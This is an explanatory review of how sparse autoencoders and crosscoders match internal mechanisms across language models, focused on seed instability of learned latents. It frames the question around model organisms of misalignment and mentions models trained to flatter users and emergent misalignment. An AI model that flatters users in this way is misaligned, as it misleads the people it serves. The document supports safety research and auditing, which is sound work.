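# How reliably sparse autoencoders and crosscoders match mechanisms across AI models

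## What it means to match a mechanism across two models

Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by analysing its internal computations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few simpler pieces, which people can often recognise as concepts, such as Arabic script, a stock legal phrase or a refusal. A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. Model diffing is the comparison of two models' internals, and a basic question in it is whether a piece found in one model also exists in the other.

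The question matters to AI safety because of model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a particular misbehaviour so that they can study it. Researchers at Anthropic made the case for building them in a 2023 post, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, and Evan Hubinger, in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, compared the work to recreating a disease in laboratory mice. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that when a model goes wrong on its own, the ground truth is often unknown and confounding variables are hard to control. Researchers who build a model organism, by contrast, know which misbehaviour they trained into it.

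A model organism, which is deliberately trained to misbehave, may not resemble any model outside the laboratory. Suppose one company trains an organism to flatter users, and another notices that its product has begun to flatter users after ordinary training on user ratings. Someone then finds a method that removes the flattery from the organism. If both models flatter because of the same internal representation (say, "this person wants agreement"), there is some reason to expect a method that acts on that representation to work on both. If the organism only learned to open each answer with praise, the method may remove the praise but have no effect on the product. Both kinds of organism would produce similar text, so researchers would like to show that an organism and a naturally misbehaving model misbehave through the same internal feature.

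The usual checks on model organisms do not establish that they share a mechanism with deployed models. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) observes that research on organisms implicitly assumes they represent deployed models well enough for findings to carry over. The paper proposes that an organism should reliably show the target behaviour, keep the general abilities of the model it came from, and produce text and internal activity without obvious traces of its special training. An organism could meet all these criteria and still misbehave for a different reason than the deployed model does.

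The methods are easier to follow with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and its chat version, which has been trained further (fine-tuned) to answer users. The chat version refuses harmful requests. The base model may already have had a "refuse harmful requests" feature, learned from text in which people refuse things, and chat training may have put it to use. Or chat training may have created the feature.

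### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. Most work on model diffing uses activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

The standard working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of vectors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a weighted sum

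$$\mathbf{h} = x_1\mathbf{W}_1 + x_2\mathbf{W}_2 + \dots$$

where $\mathbf{W}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. On a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's house, the refusal feature would have a large $x$. On a request for a pancake recipe it would have an $x$ of about zero. This is not a fanciful example: Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, cite work by Arditi and colleagues that located a residual-stream direction with a causal influence on refusal.

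It would be convenient if each feature had one neuron (one entry in the vector) to itself. Mostly this is not so. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost, but not quite, at right angles. The cost is interference. Anyone who reads off feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the activation with $\mathbf{W}_i$ gets

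$$\mathbf{W}_i\cdot\mathbf{h} = x_i\|\mathbf{W}_i\|^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} x_j\,\mathbf{W}_i\cdot\mathbf{W}_j$$

and the sum on the right is noise from every other feature active at the time. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most tokens, few of those terms differ from zero and the noise stays tolerable.

"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues weigh three definitions and commit to none, and Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. It helps to reserve "feature" for a concept that the model itself represents, if it does, and to use "latent" for a unit that an interpretability tool has learned. A latent may not capture a feature, and this causes most of the difficulties in matching two models.

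### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions while using only a few at a time. Its encoder computes a strength for each latent $j$:

$$f_j(\mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{b}) + c_j\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_j$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $c_j$ are numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so that a latent is either off or on with some positive strength. The decoder then adds up the directions of the latents that are on:

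$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_j f_j(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the decoder vector of latent $j$. The full set of these learned directions is the dictionary, and the dictionary size is the number of directions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer with 512 neurons.

Training lowers a loss with two parts, the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty on activity:

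$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{h}-\tilde{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j(\mathbf{h})$$

An SAE has far more latents than the activation has dimensions, so many combinations of latents can rebuild the same activation equally well. The penalty selects among them by favoring combinations with few active latents. In this version, the decoder vectors have a fixed length of one. Otherwise training could halve every strength, double every decoder vector, and cut the penalty without making anything sparser. Exact methods for this kind of problem are computationally hard. Bricken and colleagues also preferred a simple encoder because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE resembles one of the model's own layers, so it should be about as good at recovering features as they are.

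Ideally, one latent in the chat model's dictionary activates only when the user asks for something harmful. The SAE isn't trained to find refusal specifically, so a person or another language model labels each latent by reading the texts that activate it most.

Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on a token, and keep it low in several ways. The L1 penalty, the term $\lambda\sum_j f_j$ above, is proportional to the summed strength of the active latents, so it also pushes the strengths of useful latents below their proper values. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each token. BatchTopK keeps the $n\times k$ strongest across a batch of $n$ tokens, so a complicated token can use more than $k$ latents and a simple one fewer. After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold instead. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each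 latent, sets the latent to zero below that threshold, and leaves it unchanged above.

### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the SAE to several layers or several models at once. In the two-model form, one dictionary serves both. The encoder reads the activations of the base model and of the chat model on the same token and produces a single strength $f_j(x)$ for each latent. The decoder has two vectors per latent, one for each model, as in the notation of Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*:

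$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$$

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and, in the original version, an L1 penalty. The penalty multiplies each latent's strength by the summed lengths of its two decoder vectors, $f_j(x)\,(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$. A BatchTopK crosscoder uses this product to decide which latents to keep.

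The two lengths are the reason for the design. If a latent helps to rebuild the chat model's activations and is useless for the base model's, its base decoder vector should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm turns this into a score, which Minder and colleagues write as

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

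A latent's score compares the lengths of its decoder vectors for the base and chat models. The latent is called base-only if it scores below 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only above 0.9. For example, a refusal latent with a length of 2.0 for the chat model and 0.1 for the base model scores 0.975, so it counts as chat-only. With lengths of 1.8 and 1.5, it scores 0.58 and counts as shared. The label describes the crosscoder's decoder, so it is only indirect evidence about the models, and crosscoders can mislabel latents.

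### Probes and steering

A linear probe approaches the problem from the other end. The researcher picks a concept, collects labelled examples (requests the chat model refused, requests it answered) and trains a linear classifier on the activations, typically

$$p(\text{refusal}\mid\mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe yields one direction for one concept and needs labels, while an SAE yields thousands of directions and needs none. A probe also picks up whatever separates the two sets of examples. If the refused requests happen to be longer than the others, $\mathbf{w}$ may partly be a direction for length.

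Finding a direction with a probe or a latent does not show that the model uses it. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding the direction $\mathbf{d}$ to the model's activations $\mathbf{h}$ with strength $\alpha$, giving $\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{d}$, and observing what changes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) add a multiple of a latent's decoder vector at every token. Steering too strongly makes the output incoherent, so they set the strength for each latent to keep incoherent responses to at most 10%. They look for latents that increase misaligned behaviour when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the fine-tuned one. A true refusal latent should pass a similar test, making the chat model decline to give the pancake recipe when added and help with the burglary when subtracted.

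### Three ways to compare two models

A researcher can look for the refusal feature in both models by training a dictionary for each, running both models' activations through one SAE, or training a crosscoder on the pair.

One way to match refusal between a chat model and its base model is to train a separate SAE on each, find the refusal latent in the chat model's dictionary, and search the base model's dictionary for a counterpart. Researchers commonly score candidates by activation correlation. They run both models over the same text, record how strongly each latent fires on every token, and pick the base latent whose record correlates best with that of the refusal latent. *Towards Universality* (2024) used this method over a million tokens to compare two small models with different architectures, Pythia and Mamba, with 24,576 latents in each dictionary. The other common score is the cosine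 similarity of decoder vectors, which *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) used to compare latents between layers of a single model. It requires no text, but it assumes that a direction means the same thing in both models. This is plausible for a base model and its chat version, because chat training starts from the base model's weights, but there is no reason to expect it for models with separate origins. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the problem with word embeddings. If a random linear transformation is applied to the embeddings and undone in the weights that follow, the model behaves identically, although the individual coordinates now mean something else.

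Both scores always return a best candidate, even when it is a poor match, so someone has to choose a cut-off. The match may also not be mutual, since the best base latent may have a better partner elsewhere in the chat dictionary. Most importantly, the method assumes that each SAE will find the feature if the model has it, and will represent it at the same level of detail. That is a strong assumption, because the latents an SAE finds vary with the random seed used in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a crosscoder on the grounds that separately learned feature spaces cannot be compared directly.

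Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used one SAE for both models. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations over a sample of its pre-training data, applied it to the chat model before and after further fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. The latents don't need matching, because latent 4,000 is the same latent in both models. But the method relies on the dictionary already containing the relevant concept, and the researchers hypothesise that the representations crucial for generalisation form during pre-training. If chat training had created the refusal feature from nothing, an SAE trained on the base model would have no latent for it. The feature would end up in the reconstruction error or inflate the activations of latents that point in roughly its direction.

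A crosscoder is one dictionary trained on both models, so it needs no separate matching step and can still represent concepts that only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use it on models with different architectures. Each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model, so the models' activations can differ in length, though models that split text differently first need their tokens aligned. The crosscoder assumes that a shared feature fires on the same tokens in both models, in the same proportions, because each latent has a single activation strength for both. Suppose the base model's refusal feature fires when a character in a novel says no, and the chat model's fires when a user asks for something dangerous. One latent cannot accurately describe both. The method also assumes that if a latent's decoder vector for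 one model is short, that model lacks the concept.

Lindsey and colleagues think the last two methods answer different questions. Applying a base-model SAE to the fine-tuned model shows how fine-tuning reuses concepts the base model already had, whereas a crosscoder describes the difference between the models in terms of concepts specific to one of them. They suspect that the crosscoder is the better choice when fine-tuning has used a larger share of the computation.

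### How much sameness is enough

The methods also differ in what they count as "the same". One test is whether two latents fire on the same inputs, which Bricken and colleagues call activation similarity. Another is whether they raise the probability of the same next words. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) distinguishes strong universality, in which similarly trained models develop the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they learn similar functions but may implement them quite differently.

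Two models can share a direction without sharing a mechanism. Haseeb and Tahir distinguish models that only share a direction from models that also compute it with the same parts, such as the same attention heads, which move information between tokens. Their test copies the outputs of one model's heads into another model at the same positions and measures how much of the original effect remains. Two chat models could both have a refusal direction but compute it differently, and a tool that examines only one layer's activations would report a match.

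### Misses and false reports

Any of these comparisons can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a failure to detect a mechanism that both models have. For example, both may have a refusal feature, but the base model's SAE split it across four narrow latents or never learned it, or the best candidate fell just below the cut-off. A false report is an incorrect claim about whether the models share a mechanism. A researcher may report a shared refusal feature when the two latents track apologetic wording and the chat model's refusals depend on something else, or report that a refusal feature is specific to the chat model when the base model has it too. A miss easily becomes a false report when someone treats the failure to find a counterpart as evidence that chat training created the feature.

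Whether false positives or misses are worse depends on the purpose. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that in safety auditing, missing a difference is worse than flagging too many, so they accept extra false positives. When validating a model organism, however, a false match is worse than a missed one, because it gives researchers a reason to trust a treatment on a deployed model when it has only worked on the organism, while a missed match only deprives them of useful evidence.

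## How many features return when only the random seed changes

A base model's SAE may fail to learn a refusal feature that the model has. To judge how often SAEs miss features in this way, one can train two SAEs on the same model's activations, in the same order, and change only the random seed, which sets their initial weights. Because the model is the same, if a latent in one dictionary has no counterpart in the other, the difference comes from SAE training.

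### Two dictionaries from one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in random seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of the sixth feedforward network in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. A feedforward network is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They trained both SAEs on the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order.

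Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 30,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing items one-to-one so that their total similarity is as high as possible. Suppose latent A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Both A latents are closest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.0, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65, so the algorithm chooses the second option.

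Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors, which determine when a latent fires, and once on the decoder vectors. A latent counts as shared only if both runs give it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold, an angle of about 45 degrees, is far above chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of Pythia-160M's activations, usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The similarities fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of latents that had little similarity to their assigned partners, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans. Replacing the Hungarian algorithm with a nearest-neighbour search for each latent gave almost the same shared fraction.

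By this definition the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of returning in each run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore return in almost every run and others in almost none.

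Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them in Meta's Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested. They kept this figure when they published the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. EleutherAI, the research group where both work, reported a higher figure of about 53% for a pair of TopK SAEs in a blog post on the same research. The figures differ probably because the training settings were different.

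An orphan, a latent with no close match in the other SAE, can still look like a good feature. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then scored the explanation by how well it predicted which of 200 passages would activate the latent. One seed produced a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, which scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, activated on short strings of characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Latents that appeared in more of the nine SAEs had better explanations on average, but a convincing label on a refusal latent is still weak evidence that another training run would produce the same latent.

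### What raises and lowers the overlap

Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of latents shared between seeds falls as the number of latents grows and as a TopK SAE keeps more latents on each token, and rises with longer training. They attribute the disagreement to the SAE loss, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change to the weights can improve), so different starting weights lead to different solutions. A dictionary with more latents may also split one general latent into several narrower ones, and two runs may split it differently.

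The width effect is large enough that a very small dictionary can be almost perfectly stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with only 15 latents to sort a reasoning model's sentences into kinds of reasoning step. They retrained it with five seeds, applied the same matching method, and found that on average 93.3% of the latents matched. But 15 latents can capture only the broadest distinctions in the data. Finding a specific concept in ordinary text would normally require a much larger dictionary, which would be less stable.

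The training rule also affects how many latents return. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which more than 90% of SAE latents for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, returned with a new seed, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* by Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024). The earlier SAEs used an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap for L1 SAEs than for TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at the same level of sparsity. They point out that the earlier dictionaries were smaller than theirs, but size can't be the whole explanation. Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 latents, and about 26,000 were still in use at the end of one typical L1 run, not far below the 32,768 in the Pythia SAEs that shared 42%.

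Shared starting weights can also make dictionaries look more alike than they are. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between adjacent layers in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and reported good matches. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the positive results probably depend on this. The shared seed probably matters because latents with the same number start out pointing the same way in different SAEs. If layers 10 and 11 have similar activations, for example, training may leave latent 500 near the same direction in both layers' SAEs. SAEs with separate starting points could have covered the same activations with different latents, so the match would reflect the common starting point as well as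 what the layers have in common. Comparisons between SAEs of two models can have the same problem, and one warning sign would be that matched latents tend to have the same number in both dictionaries.

Most seed experiments feed every SAE the same tokens in the same order. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that this shared order probably makes features easier to match across seeds. If so, fully independent training runs would agree even less than the published figures suggest.

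### A reappearance probability for each latent

A single percentage for a whole dictionary isn't much help to someone who cares about one latent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimate a separate number for each one. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. They set one SAE aside as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. The reappearance probability of latent $i$ is the fraction of those SAEs that contain a close match:

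$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)},\mathbf{d}_j^{(s)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $N$ is 95, $\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ in the anchor SAE, and $\mathbf{d}_j^{(s)}$ ranges over the decoder vectors of SAE $s$. The term in braces is 1 when the best match reaches 0.7 and 0 otherwise. If a refusal latent has a match in 57 of the 95 SAEs, its reappearance probability is 0.6. This method compares only decoder vectors and lets several latents share a partner, but one-to-one Hungarian matching selects almost the same latents.

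On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but latents varied widely. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. They call the roughly 10% that reappeared in at most 5% of the runs unstable. The remaining 38% fell in between. Longer training reduced the unstable fraction at first, but it levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

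Explanations of unstable latents tend to describe how words look, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while explanations of stable latents more often describe phrases, grammatical roles or topics, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the unstable explanations and 11.3% of the stable ones. GPT-5, shown only the explanations, classified 100 of them as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

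Unstable latents were also rarer, firing on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. Breadth might make a concept like refusal fairly likely to return, but rarity alone could still make it unstable, because a concept that matters for safety may well be rare in the ordinary text that researchers use to train an SAE.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether unstable latents matter to the model. They set a group of latents to zero, replaced GPT-2's activations with the resulting SAE reconstruction, and measured how much worse the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions became. Because unstable latents fire less often, they removed four for every stable one. Going by the average rates, this overcompensates, because four unstable latents fire on about 0.72% of tokens in total and one stable latent on 0.44%. Even so, removing the unstable latents did little damage,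 much less than removing the stable ones.

So the latents that return across seeds hold most of what an SAE captures about ordinary text. But the test measures the average damage from removing latents over ordinary text. Removing a latent that fired only when a user asked for help with a weapon would hardly change that average, even though it might be the latent an auditor was looking for. The result is a good reason to trust stable latents, but not to ignore a particular unstable one.

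### Two sets of axes for one plane

When a latent does not return, the new SAE may have missed that part of the activations, or it may have covered the same part with different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the second often happens, and a drawing on a sheet of paper shows how.

Suppose a model represents twenty rare word fragments as twenty directions in a plane, and an SAE uses only three latents for that plane. The three unit-length decoder vectors point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees when the SAE is trained with seed A, and at 60, 180 and 300 degrees with seed B. Either set can reach any point in the plane by adding positive amounts of two neighbouring vectors. For a point one unit from the origin at 30 degrees, seed A's SAE adds 1.155 of its 0-degree vector and 0.577 of its 120-degree vector, while seed B's adds 1.155 of its 60-degree vector and 0.577 of its 300-degree vector.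 Both reconstructions are perfect and use two latents with the same total activation, so neither the reconstruction error nor a sparsity penalty favours one set over the other.

Yet no latent has returned. Each of A's arrows is 60 degrees from the nearest of B's, which gives a cosine of 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7. A person reading the texts that activate the latents would also label the two sets differently, since each arrow responds to a different mix of fragments. Someone comparing latents one by one would conclude that the two SAEs had nothing in common, although they describe the same sheet.

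Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with known features. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the plane itself was similar from run to run.

The GPT-2 SAEs show a similar pattern. Unstable decoder vectors take up about 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80–81% for stable ones. The main directions that span one SAE's unstable vectors also account for another SAE's unstable vectors nearly as well as they account for the first SAE's. But a subspace that fills about three fifths of the space is large, so two SAEs can agree on it without agreeing on a specific feature such as refusal. Gerasimov and colleagues say that they have evidence for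 one way instability can arise, but no proof that every unstable latent arises this way.

As a control, SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable latents largely disappeared, although many latents still received plausible explanations. So stability reflects something the model learned, which plausible explanations alone may not.

### Attempts to make SAEs agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs need not disagree across training runs. They want researchers to report an SAE's consistency as routinely as its reconstruction error, partly because nobody can reuse the labels from one run if the next produces different latents. They match decoder vectors with the Hungarian algorithm and report the average cosine of the matched pairs, ignoring sign. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, the average was 0.80.

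This 0.80 is an average cosine, while the 42% from Paulo and Belrose is the share of latents that match, so comparing them doesn't show that the problem has mostly gone away. An average of 0.80 could mean that 80% of pairs match perfectly and the rest are perpendicular, or that every pair has a cosine of exactly 0.80. With a threshold of 0.7, 80% of latents would count as shared in the first case and 100% in the second. The 0.80 is also the best result from a search over training settings, which Song and colleagues picked by this same score. The familiar unevenness remains, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent.

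In theory, SAEs trained with different seeds can learn the same features. Suppose that each activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ directions, that no two different combinations of $k$ directions give the same sum, and that the SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly. Then, given enough suitable data, their dictionaries must be identical except for the order and scale of their latents. A TopK SAE uses at most $k$ directions by construction, but real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly. The theorem also uses $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples, where $d$ is the dictionary size, which is more than $10^{240}$ for 16,384 latents with 40 active. SAEs may agree with much less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

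Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data that had 80 true features. Each SAE recovered the true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two SAEs agreed with each other at only 0.77. When an SAE has more latents than there are true features, several candidates can fit the same feature about equally well, and different runs keep different ones. Two dictionaries can therefore disagree even when both are close to correct.

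Studies disagree on whether TopK or L1 SAEs are more consistent across seeds. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent, while Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found the reverse. In the GPT-2 experiments, an L1 SAE with about 62 active latents had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones, against 52% and 10% for a TopK SAE with 64. However, the L1 SAE reconstructed the activations less well, capturing 83% of their variance compared with 89% for TopK. Rare latents may explain part of the disagreement, because the L1 SAE that Song and colleagues trained had many latents that hardly ever fired, and these lowered its average consistency. The models, layers and training recipes also differ, so these results are not enough to conclude that either rule is more stable in general.

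Even a stable dictionary does not settle the matter, because two SAEs can have similar decoder vectors and use them on different tokens. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, build this into a definition. Let $\mathbf{f}$ and $\mathbf{f}'$ be the encoders of two independently trained SAEs, and $D$ and $D'$ their decoders. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, some reordering $\Pi$ of the latents (which may also flip signs) gives

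$$\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{h})-\Pi\,\mathbf{f}'(\mathbf{h})\|\le\epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \|D-D'\Pi^{\mathsf T}\|\le\epsilon_D$$

for practically every activation $\mathbf{h}$, with small error terms $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$. In words, retraining should give nearly the same directions and nearly the same latent strengths on each token.

Ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M failed the test on latent strengths. The matched decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.81, about what Song and colleagues found. But of all the latents active on a token in either SAE, only about 40% were active in both. With 40 latents active per SAE, roughly 23 coincided. This matters for anyone who pairs latents by activation correlation, since even two SAEs of one model often differ in which latents are active.

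Nelson and colleagues tried three changes: allowing negative activations, so that one latent can cover a direction and its opposite; a penalty that keeps latents which tend to fire together close to perpendicular; and a multi-step encoder. On synthetic data, the three changes together raised the overlap of active latents to 99.7%. On Pythia-160M, negative activations alone raised it from 40% to 63%. Adding the penalty lowered it to 53%, and then adding the multi-step encoder lowered it to 38%, slightly below the original 40%, although this last version had the lowest reconstruction error. They suspect that the remaining obstacle is in the training process.

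Another remedy is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on squared weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among latents still in use, the fraction shared across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, by the same strict test on encoder and decoder that Paulo and Belrose used. However, about 90% of the latents died. In the setting they examined most closely, about 1,700 of 16,384 latents survived, so about 600 would be shared. Two per cent of the full dictionary would be about 330, so the number of shared latents perhaps doubled, while the percentage grew more than tenfold. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small SAE without the penalty to check.

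Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared. They then started a new SAE from the 16,384 most reproducible latents. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. An SAE started from the least reproducible latents did worse than one started from random weights and given the same brief training. The method requires several training runs, and its selection step discards features that most runs miss. That loss is probably acceptable to a researcher trying to avoid false reports of a shared mechanism.

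Training for longer may be the easiest way to make more features return across seeds, if the SAE isn't already well trained. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, with 8,192 latents and 64 active per token. They label a latent stable if it has a match in both of two other seeds and unstable if it has a match in neither, and they leave it unlabelled if it matches in only one. The stable share of labelled latents rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after 1 billion, when stable latents made up 64% of all latents. Longer training wasn't enough in every setting. With 256 latents active per token, most of the dictionary never fired, and only about 16% of the latents that did fire were stable.

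Lim and colleagues also looked for signs of stability that need only one SAE. The best single sign was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to return. The researchers had expected the opposite, which seems plausible because vectors in a crowded region have plenty of freedom to rotate. A latent in a crowded region might also pass for stable just because some neighbour falls within the matching threshold, so they checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens. They do, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates show almost none. A simple classifier that combines crowding with five other statistics ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. This could save a research team from training dozens of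 SAEs to vet a single latent, though someone has to train several SAEs once to provide the labels.

### The same-model ceiling

These results give a baseline for judging the overlap between two different models. Suppose someone trains one SAE on a model organism and another on a deployed model, and finds that 35% of the latents match. If two SAEs of the same model share only 42% of their latents, then this method would match only about 42% even if the two models were identical. The observed overlap is $35/42$, or 83%, of that maximum, so most of the apparent difference between the models comes from the method.

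The calculation only works if the ceiling comes from the same kind of SAE, of the same size and with the same training, and if the researcher uses the same matching rule for both comparisons. The published figures are not interchangeable:

| Source | SAE | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents, TopK | Latents with the same partner by encoder and decoder, cosine at least 0.7 | 42% |
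| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents | Same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents, TopK | Average chance of a decoder match in another seed | 0.75 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents, TopK | Average cosine of matched decoder vectors | 0.80 |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 latents, TopK, 1 billion tokens | Latents with a decoder match in both other seeds | 64% |
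| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,384 latents, TopK, no weight penalty | Latents with the same partner by encoder and decoder, cosine at least 0.7 | under 2% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, 15 latents, TopK | Latents matched one to one, cosine at least 0.7 | 93% |

The gap between the two Pythia-70M rows is the most striking because both groups trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 3. Jedryszek and Crook use a stricter test, but that doesn't explain the gap, since fewer than 10% of their latents had a close match even by decoder vector alone. Differences in dictionary size and training length are plausible reasons. The 35% overlap between two models would be 55% of the maximum with a borrowed ceiling of 64%, but an impossible 117% with a borrowed ceiling of 30%. A research team therefore needs to measure its own ceiling by retraining each model's SAE with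 fresh seeds.

A ceiling also describes the dictionary as a whole, while a claim about a shared mechanism usually concerns one latent, so that latent's reappearance probability is more useful. If a refusal latent has a reappearance probability of 0.3, a new SAE trained on the same model will lack it 70% of the time, and five new SAEs will all lack it about 17% of the time ($0.7^5$).

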